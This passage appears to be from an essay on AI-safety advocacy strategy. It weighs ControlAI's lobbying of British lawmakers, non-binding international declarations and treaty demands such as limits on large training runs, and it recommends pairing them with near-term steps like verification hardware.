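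ControlAI's experience suggests that lawmakers will at least listen to an ambitious demand. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns and recommends giving ControlAI more money. The group has led two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. But adding a name to a list is easy for a politician, and Britain has not prohibited superintelligence.

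Critics can reply that governments often answer a huge demand with statements alone. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but the declaration binds no developer. A movement that spends years on a treaty may also neglect smaller measures that lose value with delay, such as a chip registry. Leaders may also refuse to act. Five days after the Paris march, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) ("Trump rejects global AI regulation") reported that Xi wanted to cooperate on safety but Trump had rejected global rules.

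Whether an ambitious demand is worth making depends on why governments can't enforce it. Campaigners have good reason to demand a limit on large training runs. It lacks political support, but public pressure can create that, and inspectors could check much of it. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Campaigners should drop the demand for a recall of open weights, because public pressure can't make a recall enforceable.

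Even the first demand has a deadline. Scher and colleagues accept that new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement they propose, so a movement that needs ten years to change politics may win a treaty that inspectors can no longer enforce.

A campaign can reduce the drawbacks of an ambitious demand by pairing it with a step governments could take this year. Brakel, for example, asks for verification hardware alongside a future deal. A leaflet might read, "We want the United States and China to stop training more powerful AI until we know how to control it. This year, we want Congress to pay for the equipment that would let each side check on the other."
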